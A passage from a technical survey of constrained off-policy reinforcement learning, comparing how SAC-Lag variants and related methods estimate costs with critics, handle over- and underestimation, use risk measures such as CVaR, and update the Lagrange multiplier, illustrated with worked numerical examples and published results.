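Using that minimum on the cost side makes the error worse. Suppose two cost critics estimate the same action, whose true cost is 1, with independent errors that are equally likely to be +0.2 or −0.2. The smaller estimate averages 0.9, so taking the minimum adds a downward shift of 0.1 to the one the actor already causes, and bootstrapping multiplies the total. Taking the maximum instead adds an upward shift of 0.1. A programmer who reuses a double-critic class from the reward side needs to check whether it returns the minimum or the maximum.

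A single critic trained on the penalised reward r − λc avoids this problem. Because cost is subtracted, taking the minimum over twin critics gives a cautious estimate of cost as well as reward. This may help explain why Markowitz and colleagues found that SAC and TD3, trained with a fixed penalty, underestimated the value of their actions.

With separate critics, the upward shift from the maximum need not match the downward shift from selection. If it is larger, the resulting overestimate accumulates through bootstrapped targets, just as an underestimate does. Gao and colleagues note that the policy avoids actions with high estimated cost, which limits how far overestimates spread. But the agent also collects no new data on the actions it avoids, so the errors can persist. A critic that overestimates cost can therefore keep an agent away from safe and rewarding behaviour for a long time.

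Perhaps for this reason, few implementations always use a maximum over cost critics in the cost target. OmniSafe has a single cost critic, so its target uses neither a minimum nor a maximum. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* uses a maximum on one of its seven tasks, the humanoid.

### Why the level of the estimate matters

The actor uses only the slope of Q_c, but a multiplier that depends on the critic is updated by comparing the value of Q_c with the limit d. Wu and colleagues emphasise that reward estimates, by contrast, can be far from the truth and still be useful as long as they rank the actions correctly. If the true cost is just over the limit and its estimate is just under, λ falls when it should rise.

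The one-state example, where the true cost is a², the limit is 0.25 and the best permitted action is a = 0.5, makes the consequence concrete. Suppose that the critic's estimate is 0.11 too low for every action:

Q_c(a) = a² − 0.11.

The actor still picks a = 2/(1 + λ), but the multiplier now stops moving when the critic's estimate, a² − 0.11, equals the limit of 0.25. This happens at a = 0.6 and λ = 2.33, where the true cost is 0.36, which is 44% over the limit. The reward is 2.04 instead of 1.75, so this run looks better than a correct one on a plot of reward alone.

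If the cost estimate is 0.11 too high, the agent settles at a = 0.37, where the true cost is 0.14 and the reward is 1.36, 22% below the best permitted reward. If the estimate were more than 0.25 too high, no action would appear to meet the limit. The multiplier would then rise without bound and push the agent toward a = 0, where both cost and reward are zero.

OmniSafe avoids the constant error by updating λ from measured episode costs, although errors that vary across actions still distort its actor's updates. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, keep the critic's estimate but try to correct its offset. They estimate the offset by subtracting the average discounted cost of the current epoch's episodes from the critic's average estimate over a minibatch. In the one-state example, this would give −0.11 and correct the critic completely.

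In a longer task, the two averages cover different states, with different amounts of the episode left. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the correction a heuristic. They use it only to find a nearby, safer action that guides the actor's update, and the multiplier's loss still contains the uncorrected estimate. None of their ablations removes the correction by itself, so the full method's good results are little evidence that the correction helps.

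Gao and colleagues add an extra cost near states where the agent has incurred costs before, and adjust its size according to the measured bias. A fixed safety margin is simpler, but they found that it works badly. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell. Violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3, so a larger margin did not reliably make the agent safer. A constant raises the estimate everywhere and gives the actor no information about which states are dangerous.

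### The diagnosis by Wu and colleagues and the UCB critic

Wu and colleagues provide the main evidence that cost critics in off-policy methods underestimate costs. While training SAC-Lag on two tasks, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimates. The estimates were far too low, and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. Two tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim, but Gao and colleagues' measurements on other algorithms agree with this result.

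Their remedy is to train several cost critics and act on a deliberately high estimate. All E critics have the same architecture and learn from the same data, but start from different random weights. The actor and the multiplier use the upper confidence bound

Q_c^UCB(s, a) = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose that four critics estimate a cost of 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5, and that the discounted limit is 2.5. The mean is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The upper bound, which is the mean plus k standard deviations, is 2.31 when k = 0.5, within the limit, and 2.65 when k = 2, above it.

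The standard deviation across the critics indicates how uncertain the cost estimate is. Where the buffer holds many similar transitions, the critics should converge to similar estimates and the margin should be small. Their estimates differ more for rarely seen actions, so the margin is larger where selection bias is likely to be worst. An actor trained on this bound favours actions with high reward and well-established cost, a preference that a constant margin cannot create. With two critics and k = 1, the bound equals the larger estimate, so taking the maximum over twin critics is a special case.

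The complete algorithm is called conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL) because it also adds a quadratic penalty that steadies training. CAL adds its margin only to the cost estimates used to update the actor and multiplier. Each critic's training target is c + γ times its own target network's estimate, so the margin does not accumulate through bootstrapping, as a maximum inside the target would. However, an error shared by all the critics does not increase their standard deviation, so the bound cannot correct it.

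In the test on SAC-Lag, a bound with k = 2 stayed above the measured cost. In ablations of the full algorithm, a larger k generally lowered the cost in both training and testing, but too large a value limited reward. With k = 0, violations were significantly more frequent, and on two of the button-pressing tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the agent never settled on a policy within the limit. CAL kept its quadratic penalty in these runs, so the penalty evidently could not make up for a cost estimate that was too low.

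The number of critics mattered less. Adding critics generally lowered the cost, but the benefit was clearer on the hard CarButton2 task than on the hopper or PointButton2. Wu and colleagues used four critics for the velocity tasks and six for navigation. They set k to 0.5 on every task except PointPush1, where they used 0.8. Later users have changed these settings. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) runs CAL as a baseline with eight cost critics, and *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* sets both k and the number of critics separately for each task.

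Caution about cost matters even more in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates by acting on them. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same bound, even though it narrows the set of policies that count as safe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to fit the rest of the data while requiring its average cost estimate for unsafe or unfamiliar actions to stay above a chosen threshold.

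### Sparse costs and early training

Wu and colleagues found that the UCB critic's bound was too high early in training for the hopper, as intended, but not for PointButton2. They attribute the failure on PointButton2 to its sparse cost, which makes the cost values harder to learn.

Selection by the actor is only part of the explanation in such a case. A new network usually outputs values near zero, and in a navigation task nearly all of the stored costs are zero too. The estimates therefore start too low before the actor has selected anything, and they rise slowly as bootstrapping carries the occasional cost backward through earlier states. All of the critics in an ensemble start this way, so their estimates may agree closely and still be wrong. The standard deviation is then small, which makes the margin small as well.

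Li and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion about sparse costs in the 2026 paper that introduced COX-Q. This off-policy method combines a new exploration rule with critics that learn the distribution of costs. On the velocity tasks, the exploration rule had a large effect on the cost incurred during training. On the navigation tasks, the full method performed about the same as a version with another exploration rule and a version with no special exploration.

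Li and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the new exploration rule differs from the older one mainly when the directions that would raise reward and lower cost conflict. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases on the navigation tasks during the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on PointPush1. Second, the cost critic's estimates were too low early in training when compared with recorded evaluation episodes, and during that period the agent broke the limit in both training and testing. They conclude that underestimation, not the exploration mechanism, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

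The experiments varied the exploration rule while keeping the same type of critic, so they give fairly direct evidence that exploration matters little on these tasks. The evidence that underestimation caused the violations depends more on timing. The violations occurred while the cost estimates were low, but no experiment removed the early bias and left everything else unchanged. An untrained agent might also hit obstacles because it has not yet learned to steer.

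Li and colleagues suggest changing how the critic samples its data, though they did not test this. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large prediction errors more often, which would give the rare costly steps more weight. Hindsight experience replay relabels stored episodes as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal, so a failed attempt can still provide a useful example.

### Reward lost to excess caution

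A high cost estimate shrinks the set of policies the agent can use. Any policy whose upper bound is within the limit should also have a true cost within it, but a policy whose true cost is within the limit can still be excluded because its upper bound is too high. The best permitted policy may be among those excluded. Wu and colleagues point out that k alone cannot control how many policies are lost this way, because the number also depends on the ensemble's standard deviation, which is unstable during training. They expect these exclusions to disappear as the agent gathers data near a good policy and the critics' estimates converge. On the two tasks where they measured it, the standard deviation fell toward zero and the upper bound approached the true cost.

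Other tests have been less encouraging. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with the same first author as COX-Q, compared SAC-Lag with one cost critic, SACLag-UCB, which uses conservative cost critics, and CAL. On the velocity tasks, the single-critic version broke the constraint on the hopper, walker and ant, which supports the original diagnosis. The two cautious methods were safer but learned more slowly, especially on the hopper and humanoid. On the hardest goal and button tasks, they ended with almost no cost and much less reward than COP-Q. The cost limit on those tasks was 10 per episode, undiscounted, so the agents left most of it unused.

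The one-state example suggests how this could happen. In navigation tasks with a discounted limit of about 1.0, a margin just over 1.0 would make even a zero-cost policy appear to break the limit. The multiplier would then keep rising whatever the agent did. Neither paper by Li and co-authors reports whether this occurred.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, whose CAL agents earned as much reward as good on-policy methods on similar navigation tasks. One difference is that Wu and colleagues made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, whereas *COP-Q* gave every off-policy method the same library settings, with one update per step. But the COX-Q paper reports that a high update-to-data ratio makes CAL too cautious when the cost is a sparse 0 or 1, and it also lowered the ratio to one. *Safe Score Matching* and *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* both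 used ten. CAL's caution evidently depends on settings that no single experiment has varied together, and its poor reward in *COP-Q* may partly reflect a lack of tuning.

*COP-Q* is designed to stay cautious about cost while losing less reward. Standard methods estimate reward and cost pessimistically, but separately. This can be too pessimistic when critics that underestimate cost also tend to underestimate reward, because the worst cases for both are then unlikely to occur together. COP-Q trains an ensemble of critics that each estimate both values, and measures how the two estimates vary together across the ensemble. The margin on cost depends only on the spread of the cost estimates, while the margin on reward also takes this relationship into account and so can be smaller where the errors offset each other.

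On the navigation tasks, COP-Q kept its cost near or below the limit and earned more reward than SACLag-UCB and CAL. On the velocity tasks, its advantage was greatest for the humanoid, where Li, Zanger and colleagues also measured the strongest negative correlation between the two objectives, −0.39. For the walker and the ant, the correlation was close to zero and the gain was small.

COP-Q needs its critics' safety estimates to differ somewhat. In a separate set of walking tasks, where a fall ended the episode, Li, Zanger and colleagues replaced the safety signal with a 0 or 1 for whether the robot was still upright. The critics' safety estimates became nearly identical, which made their measured relationship with reward unreliable. COP-Q then had no safety advantage over ordinary twin critics, and its training was particularly unstable on the hopper and the humanoid.

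## Cost critics that learn the distribution of costs

A standard cost critic, even a perfectly accurate one, estimates only the average future cost, and two policies with the same average can carry very different risks. A distributional critic learns how the future cost varies from one run to the next, so the algorithm can also limit the cost of the worst runs.

### How a limit on the average hides costly episodes

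*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) tested several agents on a navigation task with one goal, one hazard and an undiscounted cost limit of 15 per episode. Over 300 test episodes, SAC-Lag's average cost was 14.3, within the limit, but its worst 30 episodes averaged 141.8 and the other 270 about 0.1. Ordinary SAC, which ignored the hazard, had a higher average cost (21.7), but its worst tenth of episodes averaged only 56.5.

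If costs cannot be negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean, which happens when all other episodes have zero cost. For SAC-Lag that maximum is 143, barely above the measured 141.8. The limit on average cost gave almost no protection against episodes with very high costs.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. Many papers call this fraction α, but here it is ε, since α already stands for SAC's temperature:

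CVaR_ε = E[C | C ≥ q],

where C is the total future cost and q is the level that C exceeds with probability ε. At ε = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and a smaller ε makes the agent more cautious.

If the cost follows a normal distribution, CVaR has a simple formula:

CVaR_ε = mean + k_ε × standard deviation, with k_ε = φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. The factor k_ε is 0 at ε = 1, about 0.80 at ε = 0.5 and about 1.755 at ε = 0.1. A policy whose cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 therefore has an average cost of about 18.8 over the worst 10% of outcomes. It meets a limit of 15 on the mean but not on this tail average. To meet both, it could lower its mean to about 6.2 with the same standard deviation, or cut its standard deviation to about 2.8 with the same mean.

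### Worst-Case SAC

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) built this formula into SAC-Lag and called the result Worst-Case SAC. They took the normal approximation from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which favours this approximation because the algorithm must compute CVaR for every sampled transition at every update.

Worst-Case SAC has two cost networks. One estimates the mean, Q_c, in the usual way. The other estimates V_c, the variance of the discounted future cost. When Q_c is exact, the training target for V_c simplifies to

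γ²(E[V_c(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_c(s′, a′)]).

The first term is the variance that remains after the next step. The second arises because the next state and action are random, and some lead to higher future costs than others. The loss for the two networks is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation.

The algorithm then replaces Q_c with

Γ(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + k_ε √V_c(s, a)

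in both the actor's loss and the multiplier update, which compares the average Γ with the discounted limit d. Of two actions with the same reward and mean cost, the actor now prefers the more predictable one. With ε = 1 the algorithm reduces to SAC-Lag.

On the task with one hazard, Worst-Case SAC with ε = 0.1 reduced the average cost of the worst tenth to 14.3, just inside the limit of 15. Its mean cost fell to 1.4, but its return fell to −0.43, compared with returns of 0.27 for SAC-Lag and 0.97 for ordinary SAC. A milder setting, ε = 0.9, beat SAC-Lag on both return (0.56) and the average cost of the worst tenth (31.4). With only three training runs per setting, these differences in return are uncertain.

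The multiplier update averages Γ over states, but Γ covers only the randomness that remains after a given state, so the average can meet the limit even when the worst episodes exceed it. A better critic would not fix this. Suppose half of all episodes start in a state where a cost of 30 is certain, and the other half in a state where a cost of 0 is certain. Γ is then 30 for the first state and 0 for the second. The average of 15 meets a limit of 15, although the worst tenth of episodes have a cost of 30. Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one that keeps Γ within the limit at every step, but a single multiplier cannot enforce that.

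### From a normal distribution to quantiles

A normal distribution is symmetric, whereas safety costs are often zero with an occasional large value. An agent that incurs no cost in 90% of episodes and 142 in the rest, much like SAC-Lag above, would have a mean cost of 14.2 and a standard deviation of 42.6. The normal formula underestimates its average cost over the worst 10% of episodes, giving 89 instead of 142. For mild risk levels the formula overestimates the cost, giving 22.5 instead of 15.8 at ε = 0.9.

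Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore replaced the two networks with an implicit quantile network. The τ-quantile of the cost is the value that the cost stays below with probability τ. The network takes τ as an extra input and outputs an estimate Z_τ(s, a). Training draws two random levels, τ and τ′, and computes the error

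δ = c + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a).

The loss weights the error by τ if the target lies above the estimate and by 1 − τ if it lies below. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an equal overestimate, so the estimate settles where about 90% of targets are below it. To get CVaR at ε = 0.1, the algorithm averages the network's outputs for values of τ drawn between 0.9 and 1.

Yang confirmed the benefit on a toy problem in which an agent chose how much risk a spy should take over 100 missions, with a limit on the total cost of the traces left behind. The total cost was roughly normally distributed, and both the normal and quantile critics kept the tail cost within the limit. In a second version, spies who gathered too little information retired after five missions, which split the total costs into two clusters. The quantile critic still met the limit at every risk level tested,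 but the normal critic met it only when ε was about 0.7 or higher, and its violations grew as ε fell.

The gap was wider on two harder Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs each and a limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost. The table shows the constrained cost, which is the mean for ε = 1 and the average of the worst half for ε = 0.5.

| Critic | PointGoal return | PointGoal cost | CarButton return | CarButton cost |
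|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ε = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 11.5 | 65.0 |
| Quantile, ε = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 1.4 | 24.0 |
| Normal, ε = 0.5 | 19.5 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, ε = 0.5 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |

At ε = 1 both algorithms constrain only the mean, so the shape of the tail cannot explain the results there. The normal version is then the same as SAC-Lag, and it exceeded the limit by 62% on PointGoal. Its multiplier had quickly settled at a small value. Yang takes this as a sign that the estimated cost was below the limit while the true cost was above it, which is the familiar underestimation of the mean. Yang suggests that the quantile critic succeeds because it improves exploration and avoids overfitting, but this is only a hypothesis.

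The quantile critic's safety also came with a large loss of return. On CarButton, the quantile agent with ε = 1 earned about 7% of unconstrained SAC's return of 21.4, so it met the limit largely by not doing the task.

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) imposes a tail limit without a multiplier. It uses a trust region, which restricts how far each update can move the policy. According to the paper, estimating CVaR by sampling becomes less accurate when states have many dimensions, which is one reason to learn the distribution with a critic.

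### Truncated quantile critics

COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, also uses quantiles to counter bias in the mean. It trains five reward critics and five cost critics, and on the velocity tasks each predicts 25 quantiles. It pools and sorts the quantiles from all five critics of each kind, drops the highest reward quantiles and the lowest cost quantiles, and trains the critics on the rest. This lowers the reward estimate and raises the cost estimate, which counters the actor's tendency to favor actions whose reward is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated. Changing the number of dropped quantiles adjusts the correction more finely than choosing between the minimum and maximum of twin critics.

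Li and colleagues drop two reward quantiles and five cost quantiles on the velocity tasks, one reward quantile and no cost quantiles in their driving tests, and none of either on the navigation tasks. They warn that truncation can suppress learning when rewards and costs are sparse, as are the bonus for reaching a goal and the cost of hitting an obstacle in navigation.

Suppose that 18 of 20 pooled reward quantiles are 0 and two are 5, because the robot seldom reaches the goal. Dropping the top two quantiles lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0, so the critic's estimate no longer reflects the reward for reaching the goal. If the same numbers were costs, dropping the five lowest would raise the mean from 0.5 to 0.67. Because truncation changes the training target, bootstrapping would compound this increase from step to step.

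For navigation, Li and colleagues keep the pooled quantiles but follow Worst-Case SAC instead, using a high estimate of CVaR over the worst half of outcomes for both the actor and the multiplier. The critics' bias approached zero during training, while the other off-policy methods, including the quantile version of Worst-Case SAC, were too cautious or unstable. In ablations on four velocity and navigation tasks, every variant with the pooled quantile critics achieved higher reward than the baselines, whichever exploration rule it used.

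### Safe Langevin SAC

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* estimates the cost with a single implicit quantile network, and the actor's penalty is λ times the CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. For reward, the algorithm trains three pairs of critics, takes the minimum within each pair and averages the three results. It also adds random noise to every gradient step of the reward critics (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), which should keep them from becoming identical and help them escape poor solutions.

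The multiplier λ is updated using the CVaR of recent episode costs, so, as in OmniSafe, an underestimate by the critic cannot directly keep λ low. Measuring whole episodes also captures differences between starting states, which Worst-Case SAC averages out.

According to the paper, if the quantile estimates have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε. The bound is 1.4δ for the worst half and 3.2δ for the worst tenth, so guarding against rarer events requires a more accurate critic.

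Over ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with an undiscounted limit of 25, Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest average cost on seven, including a tie at zero on HalfCheetah. It earned the highest return among the methods within the limit on only four, all of them velocity tasks. On the navigation tasks it often gave up a good deal of reward:

| Task | Safe Langevin SAC: return (cost) | Best return within the limit (cost) |
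|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 17.7 (8.9) | 28.4 (11.3), SAC with a PID multiplier |
| CarGoal | 22.2 (10.1) | 23.9 (21.5), SAC with a PID multiplier |
| PointCircle | 46.7 (19.2) | 69.6 (4.0), TD3-Lag |
| PointGoal | 11.0 (16.9) | 16.4 (17.4), TD3 with a PID multiplier |

A PID multiplier is set by a feedback controller. On CarGoal, the agent halved the cost but earned 7% less reward, which may be a good trade. On PointCircle, plain TD3-Lag had lower cost and higher reward.

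These figures are average costs, but the algorithm constrains the average of the worst half. That average can be at most twice the overall mean, so the agents on seven tasks, whose means are below 12.5, must also have met the limit of 25 on the worst half. For the hopper, PointCircle and PointGoal, the published averages do not show whether the agent met that limit.

The ablations support treating the reward and cost critics separately. Noise on the reward critics raised the final return and made costs less variable, but noise on the cost critic made training less stable and safety on the walker inconsistent. Three pairs of reward critics did better than one on the walker, with little further gain from five or ten. Taking the minimum over all the pairs, instead of averaging them, stopped the walker from learning. Smaller values of the risk level ε lowered the cost during training, while agents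 with a limit on the mean cost often stayed near or above that limit. Returns stayed competitive at every level from 0.2 to 1, whereas they fell in Yang's navigation tests.

### Chance in the environment and ignorance in the critic

Under a normal assumption, CVaR and the upper confidence bound of Wu and colleagues both add a multiple of a standard deviation to a mean, but they use different standard deviations. CVaR uses the spread of costs from one run to the next, which comes from chance in the environment and in the policy. The confidence bound uses the spread of several networks' estimates of the mean, which indicates how uncertain those estimates are.

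Suppose a robot passing a moving obstacle has a 5% chance of a collision that costs 40. The mean cost is 2, and the worst tenth of outcomes averages 20. Once several critics have learned the mean exactly, they agree, so the confidence bound adds no margin, but the tail cost remains 20 however much data the robot gathers. The critics may instead disagree widely about a corridor the robot has never entered, even if it always costs 2, until the robot has driven through it a few times.

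A tail limit therefore reduces reward permanently, while the loss from a confidence bound should shrink as the critics learn. A smaller ε also doesn't reliably make up for a critic that is wrong about the mean. On CarButton, the Gaussian version of Worst-Case SAC with ε = 0.5 still had a worst-half cost of 63, two and a half times its limit.

Most methods account for either the randomness of the cost or the uncertainty in the critic's estimates, but not both. Worst-Case SAC does not measure uncertainty in its critic's cost estimates, and neither does Safe Langevin SAC, which has a single cost critic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Yang points out that this method accounts for uncertainty in the estimate but not the randomness of the cost itself.

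COX-Q accounts for both randomness in the costs and uncertainty in the critics' estimates. For each quantile level, it computes the mean and standard deviation across its five cost critics, shifts the mean by a multiple of that standard deviation, and then averages the shifted values over the upper quantiles. However, the five critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, so Li and colleagues warn that their estimates may be too similar for unfamiliar actions, which would make the shift too small.

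## What the multiplier is updated from: critic estimates or measured episode costs

The algorithm raises or lowers λ based on a figure for the policy's current cost. Different algorithms called SAC-Lag get this figure from different sources, so two of them could move λ in opposite directions given the same policy and data.

One approach updates the multiplier from the cost critic's estimates. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov et al., 2024) extends SAC-Lag to help cars and other robots reach distant goals. Its algorithm draws a minibatch of states from the replay buffer, has the current policy choose an action in each, and compares the critic's average estimate with the cost limit d. Worst-Case SAC does the same with its risk-adjusted estimate. The off-policy Lagrangian method in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022)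 also bases its constraint on the critic's expected value.

OmniSafe's SAC-Lag instead updates λ from the average measured cost of recently finished episodes, and uses the critic only to train the actor. *RBGA* (2026), which trains robot hands, changes λ only after a round of data collection in which at least one episode finishes. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which plans with a learned model of the environment, also uses episode costs. A third option is to update λ from a moving average of the cost of each new step.

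### Old states in the critic's average

A critic that underestimates cost will keep λ too low, but averaging over the buffer would give the wrong cost even with a perfect critic. The average uses the current policy's actions in states that earlier policies reached, so it measures the cost the current policy would incur if it started from a random point in the robot's whole history.

Suppose a robot used to drive straight through a field of hazards and has now learned to go around it. On the new route, its discounted future cost averages 1, below the discounted limit of 2.5. From a state in the middle of the field, however, even the new policy has to cross some hazards to get out, at an average cost of 4. If 90% of the buffer consists of such states, collected by the old policy, the average over the buffer is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, so λ rises even though the new policy is safe. If the buffer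 is full and holds a million transitions, λ keeps rising for another 400,000 steps, or 400 episodes of 1,000 steps, until new states make up half the buffer and the average falls to 2.5.

The opposite error, underestimating the cost, is more dangerous. Suppose the early agent stayed near its starting point, and the current one drives through hazards at an average cost of 6. From the old states, the hazards are far enough away that the current policy's discounted cost is only 1. With the same 90% share of old states, the average is 1.5, so λ keeps falling for another 200,000 steps while the robot breaks the limit.

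Buffers of this size are common. On four of their eight tasks, Liu and colleagues train for a million steps with a buffer that holds a million transitions, so it never discards anything and the last minibatches can still contain states from the first episodes. *RBGA* puts 500,000 transitions in its buffer before learning starts. After 100,000 more steps, five-sixths of the stored states would still predate any learning, so it is sensible for *RBGA* to update the multiplier from finished episodes.

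### When in the episode the cost occurs

The constraint applies to whole episodes, but averaging over the replay buffer gives every state the same weight. Liu and colleagues, for example, define their constraint over initial states but average over replayed states in the multiplier's loss.

To separate this problem from the previous one, suppose the critic is exact and the buffer contains only states from the current policy. Episodes last 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99, and each step in a hazard has a cost of 1. The critic does not treat the time limit as a terminal state.

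| Time spent in hazards | Episode cost | Discounted cost from the start | Average Q_c over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps, spread evenly | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| steps 501 to 525 | 25 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| first 75 steps | 75 | 52.9 | 2.3 |

A cost in the middle of an episode adds to the value of every state in the hundred or so steps before it, but a cost at the start has almost no states before it, so it barely affects the average. In the last row, the robot incurs three times the permitted cost, yet the average is below 2.5, so λ falls.

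Evaluating the critic only at starting states would not solve this, because discounting shrinks late costs. The robot in the second row would appear to have used only 6% of its allowance. When cost accrues steadily, as it might for a legged robot running at constant speed, all three measures agree, so the choice hardly matters.

### Why Safe SLAC switched to measured costs

*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, a constrained form of SAC that works from camera images. A learned model condenses the images into a compact state, which the critics and the actor take as input.

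Hogewind and colleagues found that the critic's bias was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and that the techniques from the TD3 paper did not help. They blame the camera's limited view of the surroundings, off-policy learning, and one-step critic targets. They also point out that when λ depends on the cost critic, an error in that critic distorts both the direction of the actor's update and the weight of the penalty.

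Safe SLAC updates the multiplier λ using the measured, undiscounted cost of each training episode. On six Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and three random seeds, it reached a safe policy on all except a four-legged robot's goal task, where the cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate lowered both the cost and the reward on that task.

Hogewind and colleagues give no figures for the critic-based version, so their statement is the only evidence that it fails. Learning from images is also especially hard for a critic, because the robot often cannot see the obstacle it is about to hit. *SafeDreamer* claims more broadly that inaccurate critics explain why model-free Lagrangian methods perform poorly at low cost limits.

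### Noise and delay in measured costs

Episode costs vary widely. Liu and colleagues evaluated OmniSafe's SAC-Lag on the Point robot's first-level goal task, running 100 episodes with each of five trained agents. The cost averaged 21.3 with a standard deviation of 24.4, so a single episode is weak evidence of whether the average is above or below the limit of 25. If episodes are independent, the average of ten has a standard error of 7.7. Reducing this to 2.5, a tenth of the limit, takes about 95 episodes, or 95,000 steps. The policy changes during those steps, so a long average of measured costs is also out of date, though far less than a buffer of a million transitions.

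An episode's total cost is also unknown until the episode ends. OmniSafe records it only then, and its training loop averages it over a window of recent episodes. The loop keeps updating λ from the same average until another episode ends. With a single simulated robot and an update after every step, the same average pushes λ in the same direction a thousand times before the next episode ends. This delay contributes to the oscillation of λ.

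Measured costs also include the effects of random exploration. OmniSafe runs separate test episodes without this randomness, but it doesn't use their costs to update the multiplier. Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode, and random actions often carry the robot into hazards, so that it incurs 25 per episode in training and 15 in testing. λ then stops rising, and the final policy leaves 40% of its allowance unused. That is the right outcome if costs incurred during training matter, as they do on a physical robot, but it sacrifices reward unnecessarily if only the final policy counts.

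The last difficulty is that OmniSafe updates λ from the undiscounted total cost, while its actor follows a discounted critic. At γ = 0.99, a cost 300 steps ahead has 5% of the weight of an immediate one. If the violations come mostly from such delayed costs, λ has to grow about 20 times as large to deter them, and the actor then avoids immediate costs far too strongly. Hogewind and colleagues reduce this mismatch by using a discount factor of 0.995 for cost and 0.99 for reward, so a cost 300 steps ahead keeps 22% of its weight.

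### A moving average of new costs

Seo, Cho and Jung (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Secure Beamforming Against Satellite Eavesdroppers*, update the multipliers without using old states or waiting for episodes to end. Their agent steers the signal from a ground terminal toward one satellite while other satellites try to listen in. The average probability of losing the connection must stay below 0.3, and so must the average probability that an eavesdropper receives too much. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

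For each constraint, the algorithm updates a running estimate at every step,

ĉ ← 0.995ĉ + 0.005c̄,

where c̄ is the latest cost averaged over 50 simulations running in parallel. The multiplier rises when ĉ exceeds 0.3. The estimate mostly reflects the last 200 steps, or about 10,000 fresh samples across the simulations. Seo and colleagues introduced it to reduce the bias from samples gathered under earlier policies, and they argue that it also steadies λ. The cost critics still guide the actor, which uses the larger of two estimates. Because λ depends only on fresh costs, this deliberate overestimate cannot inflate it.

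The trained policy kept the two probabilities at 0.011 and 0.232. Seo and colleagues did not test a version that updates λ from replayed states, so these results do not show how much the moving average contributed.

Their problem also suits the method unusually well, because every step yields an informative cost and there are 50 simulations to average over. With a single robot and costs of 0 or 1, ten consecutive steps in a hazard would raise ĉ from zero to 0.049, about twice the permitted rate of 0.025 per step. ĉ would then need about 130 cost-free steps to fall back below that rate, so λ would rise and fall within a single episode, depending on where the robot was.

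### Converting the limit to the critic's units

Updating the multiplier from the critic's estimates works only if the cost limit is on the same discounted scale as those estimates. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode becomes about 2.5.

If a programmer compared Q_c with 25 instead, λ would rise only once the robot incurred more than 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode. A robot with an episode cost of 60, more than twice the limit, would have a Q_c of about 6, and its multiplier would drop to zero. The reverse mistake, comparing measured episode costs with 2.5, would make the limit ten times too strict.

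Papers handle the units in different ways:

| Method | Cost used to update λ | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo and colleagues | critic's average over replayed states | discounted |
| OmniSafe's SAC-Lag | average of recent episodes, undiscounted | per episode, undiscounted |
| Hogewind and colleagues | each training episode, undiscounted | 25 per episode, undiscounted |
| Seo and colleagues | moving average of the cost per step | 0.3 per step |
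| Liu and colleagues, published loss | critic's average over replayed states, discounted | 25 per episode, with no conversion given |

Seo and colleagues also express their critic's estimates in the same units as the limit. They set γ to 1 and divide each cost by the number of steps in the episode, so at the start of an episode the critic estimates the average cost per step. Without discounting, the correct value depends heavily on how much of the episode remains. Their agent can account for this because its input includes the current position in the episode.

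*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) tunes the threshold on Q_c for its SAC-Lag baseline. The cost discount factor is 0.9, so a cost 25 steps ahead gets only 7% of its full weight. The threshold therefore limits the cost expected in the near future and has no fixed relation to the total cost of a long episode.

Taken literally, the loss in the last row of the table, published by Liu and colleagues, would allow a cost of about 250 per episode, yet their trained agents averaged less than 16 on every task. They built their algorithm on OmniSafe's code, so it may have kept OmniSafe's multiplier update from episode costs. Alternatively, their code may convert the limit in a step the paper leaves out.

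### Correcting the critic with measured costs

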